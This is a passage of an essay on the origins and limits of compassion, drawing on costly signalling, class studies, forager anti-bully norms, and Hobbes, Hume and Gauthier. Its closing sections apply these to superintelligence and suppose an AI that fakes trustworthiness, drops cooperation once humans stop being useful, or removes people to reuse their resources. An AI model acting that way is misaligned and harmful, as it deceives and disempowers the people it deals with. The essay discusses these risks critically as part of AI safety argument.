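Generosity can also advertise ability. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that some displays are believable because they are expensive. A sickly peacock can't easily grow and carry a huge tail, so the tail shows peahens that its owner is healthy. Biologists call this costly signalling. If a display costs a strong individual *c*ₛ and a weak one *c*ᵥ, and being thought strong is worth *v*, the display is reliable when

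*c*ₛ < *v* < *c*ᵥ

The strong then gain by making a display that the weak would lose by copying. Zahavi called this the handicap principle. The display is useful because it burdens the giver, which is the usual complaint about generosity.

In *The benefits of costly signaling*, Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird (2003) studied turtle hunters on Mer, a small Australian island with 430 Meriam inhabitants. Men take a boat out to the reefs, and one of them jumps from the bow onto a swimming turtle. They pay for the fuel and give away the whole catch at feasts of about 175 people on average. In the nesting season, anyone can collect turtles from the beach much more cheaply. Islanders could name the best hunters when asked, but they wouldn't name the best collectors, because everyone is good at collecting if they work hard.

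At the rates the researchers observed, these generous hunters would average about 4.0 children by the age of 50, compared with 1.7 for other men. The researchers found no sign that those who ate the turtle paid the hunters back in food. Outstanding fishermen, dancers and political leaders did not have significantly more children than other men. But the researchers say they can't rule out the simpler explanation that healthy, energetic men are more likely both to hunt and to attract partners.

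Even if hunting does win partners, they may be impressed by the hunter's courage and skill rather than kindness. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* notes that the best partners are both able and willing to help. Among hunter-gatherers, successful hunters who share form more profitable relationships than successful hunters who don't, so generosity seems to count in addition to skill.

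Experiments can separate willingness to give from ability by giving everyone the same amount of money. In Barclay and Willer's *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007), two players could each give away up to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled what they gave. A third player then joined one of them for another game. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* explains that in some groups the third player was assigned a partner at random, and might or might not know what the two had given. In other groups, the third player knew and could choose. People gave most when they were competing to be chosen, which researchers call competitive altruism.

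A much larger experiment reproduced only part of this. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) recruited 2,253 people online. Some of them received 50 cents and could spend up to 45 cents helping a stranger whom someone else had treated unfairly. They gave more if a future partner would see what they did, but the chance of being chosen by that partner had no clear additional effect. About half of them got at least one question about the rules wrong, so some may not have realised there was a competition. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* used repeated games and found that cooperation did increase when players had a chance to be selected.

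Batistoni and colleagues also found that newcomers preferred the more generous of two possible partners and trusted that partner with more money. This trust was justified, since people who had given more also returned more of the money. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006) found that the people who gave most to their group in public gained the highest status in it.

A wish to impress others gives people little reason to help when nobody is watching. Using a mathematical model, Barclay (2025) found in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* that individuals who can easily replace a partner give more help that others can see but less anonymous help. The evolutionary (ultimate) cause of helping can also differ from its immediate (proximate) cause. Someone may give because she is sorry for a hungry neighbour, even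 if the tendency to feel sorry spread partly because it impressed people.

### Are weaker people more compassionate?

If generosity advertises strength, we might expect strong people to be more generous. The symptom claim, that compassion is a sign of weakness, suggests they would be less generous. Psychologists have collected a lot of relevant evidence by comparing social classes, usually measured by income, education and occupation. Class is a crude measure of strength, but people with money and a good job are at least less vulnerable than people without them.

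At first the evidence seemed to fit the claim that compassion is a symptom of weakness. In the four studies reported in *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff and his colleagues found that lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class people. For example, they gave more points to a stranger in a dictator game. Piff proposed that people with few resources live in more threatening surroundings and cope by looking after one another. On that view, their kindness is a sensible response to a hard life rather than a sign of weak character.

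Piff's studies had between 81 and 155 participants each. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used surveys with up to 37,136 people and mostly found the reverse. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, gave a larger percentage of their income, and were more trustworthy towards a stranger in a game with money. None of the eight studies found the negative effect of higher class that Piff's results would predict.

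Korndörfer and his colleagues also explain why people often believe that the poor give a larger share of their income than the rich. Among American households that donated in 2007, those with low incomes gave 4.3% of their income and those with the highest incomes gave 2.1%. But poor households are less likely to donate at all. If one in five poor households and four in five rich ones donated at these rates, the average across all households, including those that gave nothing, would be about 0.9% of income for the poor and 1.7% for the rich.

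*Social class and prosociality* (2025), the largest analysis so far, pooled 471 studies from 60 societies, with over 2.3 million participants. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous, with a correlation of 0.065. If both traits follow a joint normal distribution, about 52% of people above the median in class are also above the median in generosity, compared with 50% if there were no link. The correlation was also 0.065 when others could see the behaviour, but only 0.016 when it was private. The researchers suggest that higher-class people may care a little more about their reputation, though few of the studies looked at private giving, according to first author Junhui Wu's summary, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025).

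Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed 245 of these studies in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026). The correlation was 0.10 for help given at a distance, such as donations, but only 0.03 when the helper dealt directly with the person in need. They think working-class people feel more connected to others but have less to give.

Stark and his colleagues gave 958 people either 50 cents or 2 dollars, which they could share with a partner. Those with 2 dollars gave away 68 cents on average (34%), and those with 50 cents gave 20 cents (40%). Which group was more generous depends on whether we count the amount given or the share. People also gave more when the partner could cancel both payments, which the researchers treat as an effect of feeling connected. It could just as well be prudence, since a partner offered too little might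 cancel the payments and leave the giver with nothing.

How much people give may differ from how much compassion they feel, and some smaller studies report that lower-class people feel more. But compassion is a poor sign of weakness, because its effects on behaviour are hardly related to class.

Emotional strength may matter more than money. Goetz and colleagues argue that people who see someone suffer tend to feel compassion if they feel able to cope, and distress if they don't. A lifeguard who sees a child struggling in the water can think about the child, while a bystander who can't swim may be overwhelmed by panic. No study had tested this directly when they wrote, but there was some indirect evidence. When parents said their children could control their attention and impulses, teachers saw those children as more sympathetic up to six years later. Adults who regulate their emotions well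 also tend to report compassion instead of distress. These findings suggest that Seneca was right to worry about being overwhelmed by other people's troubles, but that compassion often goes with the steadiness he admired.

### Care for the disabled in prehistory

Archaeologists have found skeletons of people who lived for years with serious disabilities, long before there were hospitals or written laws. The best known is Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. A blow to the face had probably blinded his left eye. He had lost his right forearm, he limped, and bony growths in his ears had probably made him deaf. His injuries healed, and he lived to about 40, which was old for a Neanderthal. Many researchers have concluded that others must have fed and protected him.

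In 2024, Mercedes Conde-Valverde and her colleagues described part of the skull of a Neanderthal child from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The shape of the inner ear suggests that the child had Down syndrome, and would have caused hearing loss and severe balance problems. The child still lived to at least six. The researchers argue that the mother could hardly have cared for the child alone while living as a forager, so others must have helped. They think this help came from real compassion, since a child in that condition could not have been expected to return it.

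The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler had objected to such conclusions in 1991, in a paper on whether ancient bones can provide evidence of compassion. She pointed out that disabled people are often useful to others. A man with one arm can mind children, keep a fire going or remember where there was water in the last drought. Every group also supports members who produce little, because every group has young children. Bones can show that someone survived, but not how others treated them. A group might feed a disabled man and mock him every day, or he might have managed largely by himself. Wild chimpanzees that have lost a hand to a hunter's snare sometimes live for years.

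Dettwyler's objection is stronger for Shanidar 1 than for the Cova Negra child, who could not have survived alone. Researchers in Tanzania watched a wild chimpanzee mother care for a severely disabled infant, which lived for nearly two years. The Cova Negra child lived for six, which suggests more help. But the helpers may have been close relatives, in which case kin selection could explain their tendency to help. That wouldn't make their concern any less real, because explaining why the tendency evolved doesn't establish their motive. We can't tell from the fossil whether they were moved by the child's suffering or simply did what their group expected.

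### How foragers deal with bullies

Callicles complained that the weak band together to tame the strong, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that many foragers do something very similar. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he collected reports about small nomadic groups and concluded that they have no strong leaders because the rest of the group won't tolerate any. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

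Foragers usually start with teasing to stop anyone from dominating the group. When a !Kung hunter in the Kalahari kills a large animal, the others complain that it is skin and bones and hardly worth carrying home, so that he won't start to think of himself as a chief. If someone still tries to give orders or keep more than his share, people criticise him, ignore him or move away. As a last resort they kill him. In a survey of 50 forager societies, Boehm found reports of such executions in nearly half. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how a !Kung community killed a man called Twi, who had killed several people. They shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he was dead, men and women stabbed the body with spears so that they all shared the responsibility.

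Weapons make this possible, since they let weaker people kill even the strongest man while he sleeps, or from a distance with a poisoned arrow. Socrates' answer to Callicles, that the many are stronger than any one man, therefore fits these groups quite well. Boehm also thinks that bullies had fewer children and that, over thousands of generations, natural selection therefore favoured people with more self-control and a conscience.

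If he is right, Callicles and Nietzsche were partly right about where some moral rules come from, because rules about sharing protect people from those who could dominate them. But the people who enforce these rules include the best hunters, and together they are the strongest force in the group, so it is odd to call the rules a morality of the weak. And if compassion had already evolved from caring for children, they did not have to invent it.

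Boehm's evidence is better for recent foragers than for those of the distant past, who left no record of how often they punished bullies. He also left out foragers who settled in one place and stored food. Some of them, such as the fishing peoples of North America's Pacific Northwest coast, had nobles and slaves. So living by hunting and gathering doesn't make people equal if a few of them can control the food.

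### Whom compassion leaves out

If compassion evolved because it helped our ancestors' relatives and allies, we would expect it to be selective, and it is. Goetz and colleagues report that people feel more compassion for relatives and close friends and are more likely to help those who resemble them in values or appearance.

People also feel less compassion for those they blame. In a meta-analysis that Goetz and her colleagues cite, the more control someone had over the cause of their suffering, the less sympathy they received (a correlation of −0.45) and the more anger (0.52). In one study, blindness and cancer tended to arouse pity, while drug abuse and obesity aroused anger. This makes some sense as a defence against people who exploit kindness. But it relies on judgements about blame that are often wrong, and an injury hurts just as much when the injured person caused it.

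Group membership can affect whom people help, even when the groups are trivial. Grit Hein and her colleagues (2010) showed football fans other men receiving painful shocks and let the fans take some of the pain themselves. The fans did so more often for supporters of their own team than for supporters of a rival. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled experiments on cooperation and found that people favour their own group by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but fairly consistent effect.

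Selection may even have favoured kindness within groups together with hostility between them. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) ran computer simulations in which individuals could be willing to make sacrifices for their own group, hostile to outsiders, or both. Neither trait did well alone, but groups whose members had both tended to win wars against other groups, so the two could spread together. The simulations show only that this could have happened, and archaeologists disagree about how common war was among early foragers.

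If the same evolutionary process gave us some of our compassion and some of our cruelty, we can't defend compassion by saying that it evolved, because the same defence would cover the cruelty. People can also extend their concern beyond what natural selection favoured, as when someone sends money to flood victims on another continent. The money helps those victims just as much whether or not people evolved to care about them.

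## Whether cooperation lasts when one side no longer needs the other

Flood victims on another continent will probably never repay the people who send them money, so a donor who cared only about repayment or reputation would often have no reason to give. The same problem arises on a larger scale with any agent that becomes much stronger than everyone around it. The models of cooperation are a good answer to the claim that helping others is a handicap, but most of them require that the helper or its relatives get something back. Under these models, an agent that can gain nothing from weaker ones and has nothing to fear from them has no reason to be kind to them.

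### When the weaker side's help loses its value

Suppose a doctor treats a farmer's family, and the farmer pays her in eggs. Treating them costs her *c*, the eggs are worth *b* to her, and after each exchange there is a probability *w* of another. If she ever takes the eggs and doesn't treat the family, the farmer stops bringing them. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation holds if

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*

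Now a supermarket opens nearby and the eggs gradually become worth less to her. With *c* = 1:

| Worth of the eggs to the doctor (*b*) | Lowest chance of another exchange (*w*) | Average number of exchanges this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | Endless |
| Below 1 | None is enough | None is enough |

Below 1, she loses on every exchange even if the farmer always pays. The treatment may be worth a thousand times as much to the farmer as it costs her, but her calculation doesn't include its value to him.

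Ending the arrangement may also let her see another patient and gain *a* each time instead. The condition then becomes *w* ≥ *c*/(*b* − *a*). Even when the eggs are still worth 3, an alternative worth 1.5 raises the required chance from 0.33 to 0.67, and no chance is high enough if the alternative is worth more than 2. So a weaker partner can still be useful and be replaced by something more useful.

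### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes considered a character who reasons like this in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The "Foole" says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he thinks it reasonable to break one whenever he would benefit, especially if the benefit would put him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power, as when someone seizes a throne.

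Hobbes replies on the Foole's own terms, by appealing to his safety:

1. We should judge a decision by what the person could foresee. If someone does what will probably destroy him and is saved by luck, he still acted unreasonably.
2. Where no government keeps order, nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or cleverness. He needs allies.
3. Someone who declares that it is reasonable to deceive his allies can join them, or stay with them, only if they make a mistake about him.
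4. He can't count on their mistakes, so breaking his agreements puts his life at risk.

Hobbes adds that a rebel can't reasonably expect to win a throne, and that if he won one, he would teach others to take it from him in the same way.

This is sound advice for most people, although a Foole who kept his opinion to himself and cheated only when it was safe would be harder to answer. But the argument fails for an agent that needs no allies. Hobbes thought there were no such people, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Yet in chapter 31 he writes that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit, and he bases God's right to rule on this kind of power.

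Hobbes also says in chapter 15 that people should acknowledge one another as equals, even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. The strong therefore have a reason to make concessions as long as they want peace and the weak can refuse it.

### Hume's weaker species

A century later, David Hume described the case Hobbes had mostly set aside. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would have invented property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing a plank that belongs to someone else.

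Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and "our compassion and kindness" would be the only check on us.

Many people would object that robbing the helpless is the worst kind of injustice. Hume's claim about what we would owe these creatures depends on his view that justice comes entirely from usefulness, and we can reject that view. His account of what self-interest would lead us to do is much harder to fault.

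Hume's examples are less comforting than his talk of gentle treatment. He says that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals, and that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position with regard to the native peoples of the Americas and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. Compassion was then the only check left, and it often failed. Hume also believes that men could keep women in slavery by force if they united, but that women can usually break up the alliance by charm. He was too optimistic, since most married women in England couldn't own property in their own names until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882. Still, he noticed that a strong group may treat a weak one better if some members of the two groups are attached to each other.

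### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to improve on Hobbes's reply. He contrasts a "straightforward maximiser", who breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so, with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier thinks constrained maximisers do better in the long run because others will want to deal with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his conclusion as the claim that, where agreement among rational people is possible and beneficial, rationality requires them to keep to it.

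Like Frank's argument about sincere feeling, this depends on how well people can read one another. Let *r* be the fraction of constrained maximisers in a population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and one meeting with a random partner, the average gains are:

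- constrained maximiser: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 3*rq*

Constrained maximisers do better if *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*), where *p* is the chance that they recognise one another, *q* is the chance that they are fooled, and *r* is their share of the population. If they make up half the population, *p* must be more than twice *q*. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at reading us than we would be at reading it, so it could get the rewards of a constrained maximiser without being one.

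A sincere constrained maximiser also gives no protection to those with nothing to offer, because it binds itself only to agreements that benefit it. Gauthier accepted this, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual advantage.

Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, it doesn't exclude people just because they can't consent. We can still ask what terms a patient in a coma would accept. The more serious obstacle is that the other parties may gain nothing by including him.

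A defender of Gauthier can reply that the people who bargain may love a disabled child or a dog and insist on terms that protect them. Many such protections probably arose this way. But they depend on some of the bargainers already caring about the child or the dog, and agents who didn't care would leave both out of the bargain.

### Three routes to a kind superintelligence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, applied this difficulty to AI. They considered three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well: as a means to its other goals, by acquiring a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or by coming to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is reliable unless designers deliberately bring it about.

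Joshua Fox explains the problem with purely instrumental kindness in *Benevolence* (2012), an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. People cooperate because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation or live in a society that punishes cheats. Fox thinks these motives would work on an AI only while humans were about as powerful as the AI, because a much more intelligent AI wouldn't care about any reward or punishment we could give it. Armstrong says that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

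Cooperation can last even when the two sides aren't roughly equal in power. A doctor may be far richer than a farmer and still want his eggs, and large countries trade with tiny ones. The stronger side has reason to cooperate if the weaker side's help is worth more to it than what it gives up in return, and more than the alternatives. Great inequality makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

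A disposition to cooperate could in principle outlast the need for it. Bostrom suggested that an AI might make promise-keeping one of its final goals so that partners who could inspect its goals would trust it. But an AI that expects to outgrow its partners soon has little reason to do this. Suppose people will deal only with an AI that has made itself permanently kind. The AI expects to gain 2 from each of *n* exchanges while it needs people, and afterwards to lose 1 on each of *m* occasions when it is kind and gets nothing in return. If it counts every occasion equally, it should make itself kind only if 2*n* > *m*. Ten exchanges would therefore justify fewer than twenty unrewarded kindnesses, and a superintelligence that expected to last for millions of years might face many more.

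People who begin by being kind for their own advantage sometimes come to value kindness for its own sake, a change that Fox associates with Kant. He doubts that a very powerful AI would change in this way, based on the argument from goal stability. But that argument is weaker for an agent whose goals are still forming. A model that developers reward for helping people might learn to value helping them for its own sake. It might equally learn to value the reward, and developers could find it hard to tell which it had learned while they were still in control.

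### Could a callous superintelligence last?

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) replied to a talk Fox gave on the paper. (He is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller.) He agreed that nobody should count on benevolence to emerge by itself, but doubted that a superintelligence without it could survive for long.

One of Cannon's reasons is that a callous superintelligence might defeat itself by destroying the setting in which goals like winning wars, making money or curing cancer make sense. An AI that aimed to make money would indeed have to keep somebody to trade with. But an AI could make paperclips without people, and it could eliminate cancer by killing everyone who could get it.

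He also suspects that a superintelligence would face the same evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. Those pressures depended on our ancestors needing one another. A single superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't face them. Several superintelligences might well have to cooperate with one another, but that wouldn't guarantee that they treated anyone else well, just as slaughterhouse workers' cooperation doesn't protect the animals.

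*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a stronger case for restraint that doesn't depend on benevolence. It assumes that the superintelligence is hostile to human interests, greedy and too strong for anyone to punish. If several such AIs compete for what people produce, one that takes too much will drive its people to the others. If people have nowhere else to go, they will stop producing for an AI that takes everything, so it does better to take only some.

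A simple example shows the reasoning. Suppose that when the AI takes a share *t* of people's output, they produce 100(1 − *t*). Its income is then

100*t*(1 − *t*)

which is highest at *t* = 1/2. The AI gets 25, people keep 25, and if it took everything it would get nothing. A beekeeper leaves the hive enough honey for the winter for a similar reason.

In the worst case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity and is willing to take everything at once. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that people could still make this unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to stay alive.

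All these arguments assume that the AI wants what people make. If it could use the same land, metal and energy to produce 30 by itself, it would do better to remove the people than to collect 25 from them. Economists often answer that a stronger party can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because typing would take time away from surgery. But she can't turn his desk and salary into another surgeon. An AI might be able to use the resources that support a person to run another copy of itself, and it would then gain from keeping the person only if the person were worth more to it than the copy.

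Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that most research trains an agent to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. They argue that when such a system succeeds, people and other agents adapt to it, and the world stops resembling the one it learned from, which undermines the system. They want developers to test AI among partners that adapt, and to make institutions and human agency part of the design. This might keep an AI dependent on people for longer, but it would go against strong incentives, since companies often buy AI so that they need fewer people.

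### Farmed animals

Humans already have far more power than the animals they farm. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, people slaughtered more than 75 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion pigs in 2023. That is about nine chickens for every person alive. A typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks, often in a shed with thousands of others.

These animals are extremely useful to us, so usefulness alone doesn't protect anyone. A hen can't withhold her eggs the way the farmer in the earlier example could. Farmers have some reason to look after their animals, because a sick pig gains weight slowly. But that reason disappears wherever better treatment costs more than it earns. Each bird in a crowded shed may grow a little less while the shed as a whole makes more money.

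Cannon reports that Fox used horses to illustrate the limits of instrumental kindness. Their history fits the table of thresholds fairly well. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors and lorries took over their work. Owners sent many to slaughter and bred far fewer to replace them.

Cannon answers that the growing influence of the animal rights movement is evidence against this, and he has a point. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat horses, cattle or sheep cruelly. The European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved a law that sets minimum living space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, although its opponents warned that food would cost more. The animals could not have bargained for these laws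 or threatened anyone who opposed them. Some supporters may have been thinking about food safety, or about what cruelty does to the people who practise it, but concern for the animals surely explains much of their support.

The same laws show how limited that concern can be. The United States requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them, but the government doesn't apply the rule to poultry, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Most people say they dislike cruelty to animals, yet most still buy the cheaper chicken. A superintelligence whose concern for us was this limited might still treat us badly.

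The comparison with animals is imperfect, because we can explain what we want and argue for it. That should help with an agent that is willing to listen. But the native peoples in Hume's example could also speak for themselves, and it did not protect them.

### What compassion can do

To see what difference concern makes, suppose the doctor cares about the farmer's family for their own sake. Let *B* be the value of her treatment to them, and let *α* be the weight she gives to their good compared with her own. If we leave aside what the eggs cost the farmer, she now keeps up the arrangement when

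*wb* + *αB* ≥ *c*

The first term is the strategic reason to help, and it disappears when the eggs become worthless or when she is about to leave the village, but the second term stays the same. Without the eggs, she helps if *αB* ≥ *c*, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with concern in place of relatedness. If *B* = 3 and *c* = 1, a weight of one third is enough for her to treat the family without payment, even on a single visit with nobody watching.

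When helping takes little and does a great deal of good, very little concern may be enough. If the treatment is worth a thousand times what it costs her, *α* needs to be only 0.001. This gives some hope, because a very powerful agent could probably do a lot for us with resources that were tiny by its own standards. But *c* includes whatever the agent gives up by helping. An AI with a slight concern for people might leave the Earth alone if it had the rest of the galaxy to use, but take it apart if it wanted the planet badly enough. Farmed animals are in roughly this position, since most people wish them well but want the meat more.

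Compassion also doesn't give the weaker side the power to refuse a bad deal, which a strategic partner like the farmer with good eggs has. Hume's creatures keep what they have only by our permission, however gently we treat them. A kind ruler may be wrong about what its subjects want, and they would have no way to make it change course. People who could still choose would therefore do well to want both an AI that cares about them and enough power to refuse it.
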